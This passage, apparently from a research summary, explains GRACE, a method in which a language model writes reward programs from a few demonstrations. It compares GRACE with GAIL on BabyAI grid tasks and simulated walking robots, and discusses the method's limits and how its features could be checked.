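1. The model sees some of the agent's states and some states from random behaviour. It writes several programs that should give the agent's states higher scores.
2. The learner repeatedly picks a program, favouring the better ones, and shows the model its code along with states that it scored badly. The model revises the program, and the learner keeps the best versions.
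3. A new agent trains on the best program. If needed, its behaviour becomes a further set of examples that the programs should score lower, and the search continues.

The researchers tested this on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with balls, keys and doors. With eight demonstrations per task, the best programs perfectly separated successful states from others, including on examples the search had not used. The table shows how often new agents succeeded after training on each of three kinds of reward.

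| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Place an object between two others (new task) | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Open the matching door (new task) | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Several tasks with one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

GRACE used far fewer demonstrations than GAIL, eight instead of 2,000, but the two methods had different inputs. GAIL's network took images as input, while GRACE's programs read a table with the type and colour of the object in each cell. That table already contains most of the features a person would choose. In BabyAI, GRACE also learned only from the final state of each demonstration, so its programs had to recognise success but not work out how an agent weighs one concern against another.

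The language model may also have seen the standard tasks, and even their rewards, during its training. Sapora and colleagues therefore created three new tasks, two of which are in the table. On one of those two, even an agent trained on the true reward rarely succeeded. On the other, the agent trained on GRACE's program succeeded less than half as often as the one trained on the true reward. A program can tell success from failure perfectly and still give an agent little guidance on how to succeed. When the researchers asked the model to make rewards rise steadily along the demonstrations, agents learned some difficult tasks much faster.

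GRACE also worked on simulated walking robots, where speed must be balanced against effort. It needed about 2,000 language model calls per task. On a four-legged robot, its best score was 6,085, compared with 5,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. On a humanoid robot with many more state variables, GAIL scored 6,521 and GRACE at most 5,921. The researchers suggest that language models struggle to reason about long lists of numbers. In Baimukashev and colleagues' comparison, GAIL scored below zero on a similar four-legged robot, so its good results here suggest that their comparison may have been too easy to win.

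A person can read GRACE's program to see which quantities it uses, and an observer could use those quantities as features and fit weights to them. People still influence the features by choosing the state format, demonstrations and contrasting examples. Otherwise, the features depend on what the language model learned in training, which is harder to examine than an expert's reasons. Success rates don't measure how often a model omits or invents features, because a bad feature list can still lead to good behaviour in the tested environment. Researchers could measure this more directly by asking a model for features in simulated tasks with known rewards, then counting how many true features it omits and how many features that aren't part of the true reward receive a substantial weight.
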